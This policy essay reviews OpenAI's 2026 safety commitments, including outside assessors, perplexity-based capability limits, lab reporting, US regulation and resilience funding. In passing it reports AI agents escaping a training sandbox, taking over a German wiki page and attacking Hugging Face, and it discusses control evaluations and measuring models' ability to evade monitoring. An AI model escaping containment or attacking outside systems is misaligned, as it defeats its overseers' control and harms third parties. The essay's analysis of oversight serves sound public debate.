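*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the conditions on Apollo's reporting. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least learn where the gaps are.

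Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might reveal problems they had not thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

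Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the promise. The programme still gives outsiders access to training records and unreleased models, far more than they would get from testing a finished product. METR has also run one stress test of OpenAI's monitoring and provisionally agreed to another. Such tests are close to the control evaluations OpenAI had in mind in 2025. But these arrangements are contracts between one lab and its chosen assessors, and the labs still have no common standard.

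### Limits on capability

Pachocki proposed a basis for such a standard on 22 November 2026. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he asked labs to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. He also wanted labs to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims.

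Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge amount of text. Lower is better. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. (These must be logarithms, since perplexity itself cannot be lower than one.)

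Most benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but loss has remained informative through several generations of models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Labs can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, so a limit based on it could stop a model before it acquires its most dangerous skills.

Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosening the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same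 commitment.

Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That was accurate when he wrote it, because a limit without a number restricts no one, but it would no longer be accurate if several labs adopted a number and let outsiders check it.

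Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But Altman had also said at a Salesforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. A lab can hold both views if it keeps its own minimum standard regardless of what other labs do and adds the shared rules to it. Neither Altman nor Brockman has said what OpenAI's minimum would be if other labs refuse to join.

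The most detailed answer came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

First, loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability measure are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score (137 versus 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

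A lab could also manipulate loss with almost no effort or expense, by changing its training so that the number looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A shift to reinforcement learning is plausible, because OpenAI's August figures show that its researchers quickly moved their computing power to work the restrictions did not cover.

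Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they do, especially because a cap would give labs a new reason to improve everything else.

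Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already written of "other measurements", so the two scientists may not disagree much. Kaplan's last measure comes closest to the question OpenAI raised in November 2025, because it tracks progress towards RSI.

### Reporting, and who does the grading

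In its November 2025 reporting proposal, OpenAI called for labs and governments to measure AI's effects on the world. It gave jobs as an example and admitted that AI's effects on them had been hard to predict. OpenAI did not offer to report on research inside the labs.

OpenAI now discloses a good deal about that research. *Research acceleration* reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. "3.1 agent-workdays" means that agents ran for a combined 25 hours or so for every eight-hour day a person worked. It measures running time, so an agent that spends a day on a failed task counts as much as one that succeeds. OpenAI acknowledged that the easiest numbers to collect are hard to interpret, and that overall progress would probably be slower than these numbers suggest.

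It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. The objection is fair, though OpenAI did publish some unfavorable evidence. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Such a system can still meet OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, so little can be inferred from the result about how close OpenAI is to a system that works without that direction.

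Publishing the perplexity scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because rivals can now see more clearly where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who observed that Anthropic had shared less. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores twelve days after OpenAI's appeared. This is probably the best example so far of the sharing between labs that OpenAI had recommended.

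Voluntary reporting has been less reliable when the news is bad. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. The takeover was the kind of "new risk" OpenAI had asked labs to tell one another about.

OpenAI now believes that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also need common definitions and some outside checking, or each lab could still choose the measure that makes it look best.

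## Public oversight and the AI resilience ecosystem

In its November 2025 post, OpenAI described two schools of thought about AI and proposed a different kind of oversight for each. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving people time to adapt. The second holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen.

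OpenAI wrote that ordinary public policy should work if AI is a normal technology. It said that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of "today's technology" should face minimal new burdens, and that AI at that level should not be subject to a "50-state patchwork" of American laws. Governments would promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI and help prevent misuse.

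OpenAI did not expect "typical regulation to be able to do much" if superintelligence arrived fast. It said labs would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, and with government agencies such as the safety institutes, which test AI models. OpenAI singled out bioterrorism and self-improving AI as subjects for this work.

OpenAI tied its request for light regulation to the AI of late 2025, when the best models had an even chance of finishing a two-hour software task. A year later, the best models could finish a week's work, so the request, read literally, no longer applies to them. But OpenAI didn't say at what level of capability light regulation should end, so a company could make the same request for every new model.

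### What "normal technology" means

The phrase "AI as normal technology" is best known as the title of a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because better methods must first be turned into useful products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

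Narayanan and Kapoor used "normal" to describe how society absorbs a technology, and they expected AI to remain normal even when it was far more advanced. OpenAI used the word for a level of capability, so its label stops applying as models improve.

The essay also gives less support to light regulation than OpenAI's summary suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor called the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a "false tradeoff". For example, a 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. They also supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A review in the legal journal Jotwell pointed out that their argument does not extend to laws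 on present harms such as deepfakes, and predicted that people would misinterpret the label.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally competing with one another, to a single one. Their preference suggests that some variety in regulation is useful, though it does not amount to support for 50 different state laws. Preventing a patchwork of state laws would require federal preemption, meaning law or action that stops states from applying their own AI rules. OpenAI did not say whether strong federal rules should come first. If they do, preemption would replace many rulebooks with one, but otherwise it may leave some subjects with no rules at all.

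That risk is real because states have acted before the federal government. California and New York have both passed transparency laws for frontier AI. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

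### Does fast change make regulation useless?

OpenAI is right that lawmaking is slow. Most measures in one draft bill in Congress would take effect 18 months after it passed. In METR's latest figures, the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, it will double five times in 18 months, so AI that could do a week's work when the bill passed could do about 32 weeks' work by the time those measures took effect.

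But this is a reason to start earlier. A legislature can pass a law before anyone needs it, set conditions that bring stricter rules into force, and let an agency update the details. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes a similar case for keeping options open. It starts from a real possibility that AI will cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and from deep uncertainty about what form that AI will take. It argues that "delay carries its own risks", even though the uncertainty makes it tempting for governments to wait.

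Early rules can also be flawed because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, regulation can fix categories too soon. For example, a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides claims. This objection applies more strongly to early rules about how companies build or use AI than to early rules about testing and reporting, which would give governments useful information whichever of OpenAI's two views is correct.

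Relying on the executive branch has its own drawback. Kapoor and Narayanan count bypassing the normal process of government as one mark of an "extraordinary" intervention, along with acting before there is evidence of harm and restricting people who are not directly responsible for it. They understand the appeal, since veto points have accumulated over decades and made the US government slow. But they fear that such interventions could permanently expand government power over what people can build and publish.

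OpenAI wrote that the "high-order bit", programmers' slang for what matters most, should be "accountability to public institutions", and that the way to achieve it might differ from the past. This is a good principle, but OpenAI did not say what labs would have to disclose or who could overrule them. It named executive branches and their agencies as partners but did not mention legislatures or courts, which normally hold an executive to account. An agency that works closely with a few labs and depends on them for information may also find it hard to challenge them.

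### How a government could tell

OpenAI offered no test for deciding which view is correct. Its description of the fast scenario also combines rapid AI development with rapid spread through society, but in 2026 AI developed faster than it spread. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and became able to finish week-long software tasks, while employment studies found no widespread loss of jobs. A labour ministry could reasonably conclude that AI was a normal technology in the same month that a cybersecurity agency concluded it was not.

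For misuse, the speed of AI development matters more than the speed of adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm without waiting for companies or agencies to adopt AI. They expect society to cope because defenders can use the same tools, which is a separate argument from the one about slow adoption. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defenders.

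A government could apply different views to different problems, using ordinary policy for schools and jobs while preparing faster procedures for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by funding research on how attackers use AI and by monitoring how AI is used and how it fails. OpenAI now supports legally required tracking of AI self-improvement, which would fit that goal.

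### Lobbying and the April 2026 paper

Critics doubt that OpenAI wants effective oversight, partly because of Leading the Future, a super PAC that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the super PAC's biggest donor and that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was considered a force behind it.

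Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI responded in June that Brockman and his wife had donated in a personal capacity, that the company does not direct the group, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". WIRED reported that Lehane had helped set up the group, but he told the magazine he was not involved in its daily decisions. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

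This evidence does not show that OpenAI funds or controls the super PAC. The head of the super PAC's sister organisation called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but the company denied it. Still, a politician considering an AI bill has to take the $25 million into account, whether or not Brockman gave it on OpenAI's behalf.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, with ideas ranging from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that such large changes would not happen on their own, and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He suggested that the AI industry instead put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda.

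Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's vaguer earlier documents and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. He had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, and hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed with much of the paper but told Goldman that she had heard all of it in the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024, and that the problem was the lack of "real mechanisms".

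OpenAI followed up on the paper by awarding a total of $1 million to 14 independent projects, chosen from more than 400 applications, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, August 2026). Brockman's personal gift to Leading the Future was 25 times the cash awarded. Leicht and Calvin can both be right, since a paper can contain good ideas that its publisher does little to turn into law.

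### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

American policy in 2026 has so far looked more like OpenAI's proposal for fast change than its proposal for AI as a normal technology, because the executive branch and the labs have worked out the main arrangements between them. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

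The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Financial auditors are useful largely because they check accounts against rules the client did not write. If the January standards are vague, the AI auditors may end up checking each company against its own promises. The accord is also American, whereas OpenAI had argued for coordination among several countries.

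Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law, as Transformer (2026) explained in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
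- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This is the bill with the 18-month delay.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so none would end the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI wants to avoid. They would, however, provide the accountability to public institutions that OpenAI said should come first.

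### The cybersecurity comparison

OpenAI considered an AI resilience ecosystem "essential" on either view of the future. It pointed out that an entire field, rather than any single policy or company, had made the internet safe, using software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. OpenAI did not name the AI equivalents, and some are much easier to find than others.

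Security software has the clearest counterpart, which is AI tools for defenders. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) described the money as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools. Britain's new AI biosecurity lab has a similar arrangement. The government is paying £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access, according to Stan's *UK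 funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Such help can be very useful, but a credit usually costs the seller less than its face value, and the recipients come to depend on the seller's products.

Encryption lets people use a network they do not trust, because the mathematics protects a message even if someone intercepts it. AI has no good counterpart, since nobody can offer a similar guarantee about how a model will behave. The history of encryption also complicates OpenAI's call for governments to build the ecosystem through industrial policy. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of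 online banking and shopping.

The nearest equivalents to standards are the shared control evaluations that OpenAI suggested and the minimum controls due under the White House accord in January. Neither is a common standard yet.

Monitoring would mean collecting reports of AI incidents, as security teams collect reports of attacks. The AI Incident Database already does this, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists miss. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events and that the European duty to report also has "key limitations". One of OpenAI's August grants went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, to work out how labs and experts in different countries can legally share information about biological risks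 from AI. Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy there, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* that sharing this information is difficult between labs as well as between countries.

The counterpart to emergency teams is being planned. The Institute for Security and Technology will use another of the August grants to define the warning signs of uncontrolled self-improvement, classify incidents so that labs can describe them to one another, and set out when a lab should bring in the government. The projects last six months, with reports due in 2027. They should produce a useful plan, but a team to carry it out will still need funding.

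OpenAI wrote that cybersecurity had reduced risk to "a level society could live with" without eliminating it. That worked because most attacks were survivable, and defenders learned from each one. The learning was still painful, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. An engineered pandemic, or a superintelligent system that nobody could control, might leave no chance to learn from the first failure.

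Resilience measures can partly protect against biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials however capable AI becomes. Governments have no similar list of physical supplies to monitor for an AI system that escapes control. Resilience can therefore supplement, but not replace, OpenAI's requirement that superintelligence be aligned and controlled before anyone deploys it.

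Some resilience measures suit one of OpenAI's two scenarios better than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted such measures into four groups. They considered three groups, which include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, helpful whatever happens. The fourth, which includes open model releases and more competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

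### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The largest sum promised for resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money between them. It gave no time frame either, as the Associated Press noted in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

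In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, spending $25 billion on health and resilience would take 25 years, even if all the money went to those two areas. Taylor also announced that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would lead the resilience work.

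Around the start of June, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. This is about half of one percent of the $25 billion, but 17 times the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave away in 2024. Zaremba described four areas:

- biological defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning;
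- cybersecurity for important organisations that cannot afford to keep up with AI-assisted attacks;
- AI model safety, including independent institutions to test models;
- research on how AI affects young people.

Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would share the grants publicly "soon". On 5 November, none of the ten latest headlines on its news page announced resilience grants, although an announcement from early summer could have dropped off the list. The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health* and described projects by name. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. Until the Foundation publishes a similar list for resilience, outsiders cannot judge whether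 the money is going to independent testers, defensive technology or something else.

### Who should pay for resilience

One objection to resilience is that it moves the burden from the companies that build AI to everyone else. If a lab releases a model that makes hacking easier, hospitals and schools have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as an advantage, writing that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They think it unfair to restrict a toolmaker for what criminals do with a tool that has many good uses.

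This is a reasonable defence when a criminal misuses a model, but it does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's own agents did the damage during the company's own work. In such cases the developer is best placed to prevent the harm, and the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would give it a reason to do so by making it pay. Public spending on resilience would not create that incentive, and could weaken it if companies expected others to absorb the damage.

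Zaremba's essay contains an argument against leaving safety to the developers. He wrote that OpenAI's early team believed making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, but "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". He is right that alignment is not enough. A model that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to break into a power grid, and no lab can ensure that its competitors' models refuse. Society therefore needs defences of its own, but this argument does not settle whether taxpayers, the Foundation or the AI companies should pay for them.

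A separate problem is that the Foundation depends on OpenAI for its wealth, which is mostly shares in the company. Taylor presented this as a strength when he announced the arrangement, since the shares will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds". But two of Zaremba's four areas could produce findings that hurt OpenAI. A study might show that chatbots harm teenagers, or an independent tester might conclude that a new model is unsafe to release. The Foundation would then have paid for research that lowers the value of its shares. Grantees who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish such results, even if nobody at the Foundation pressures them.

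A serious accident with an OpenAI model would also probably lower the company's share price, which would reduce the Foundation's money for resilience when society needed it most. The Foundation could reduce both risks by selling some of its shares early and by letting an outside panel choose who receives the grants for model safety and research on young people.
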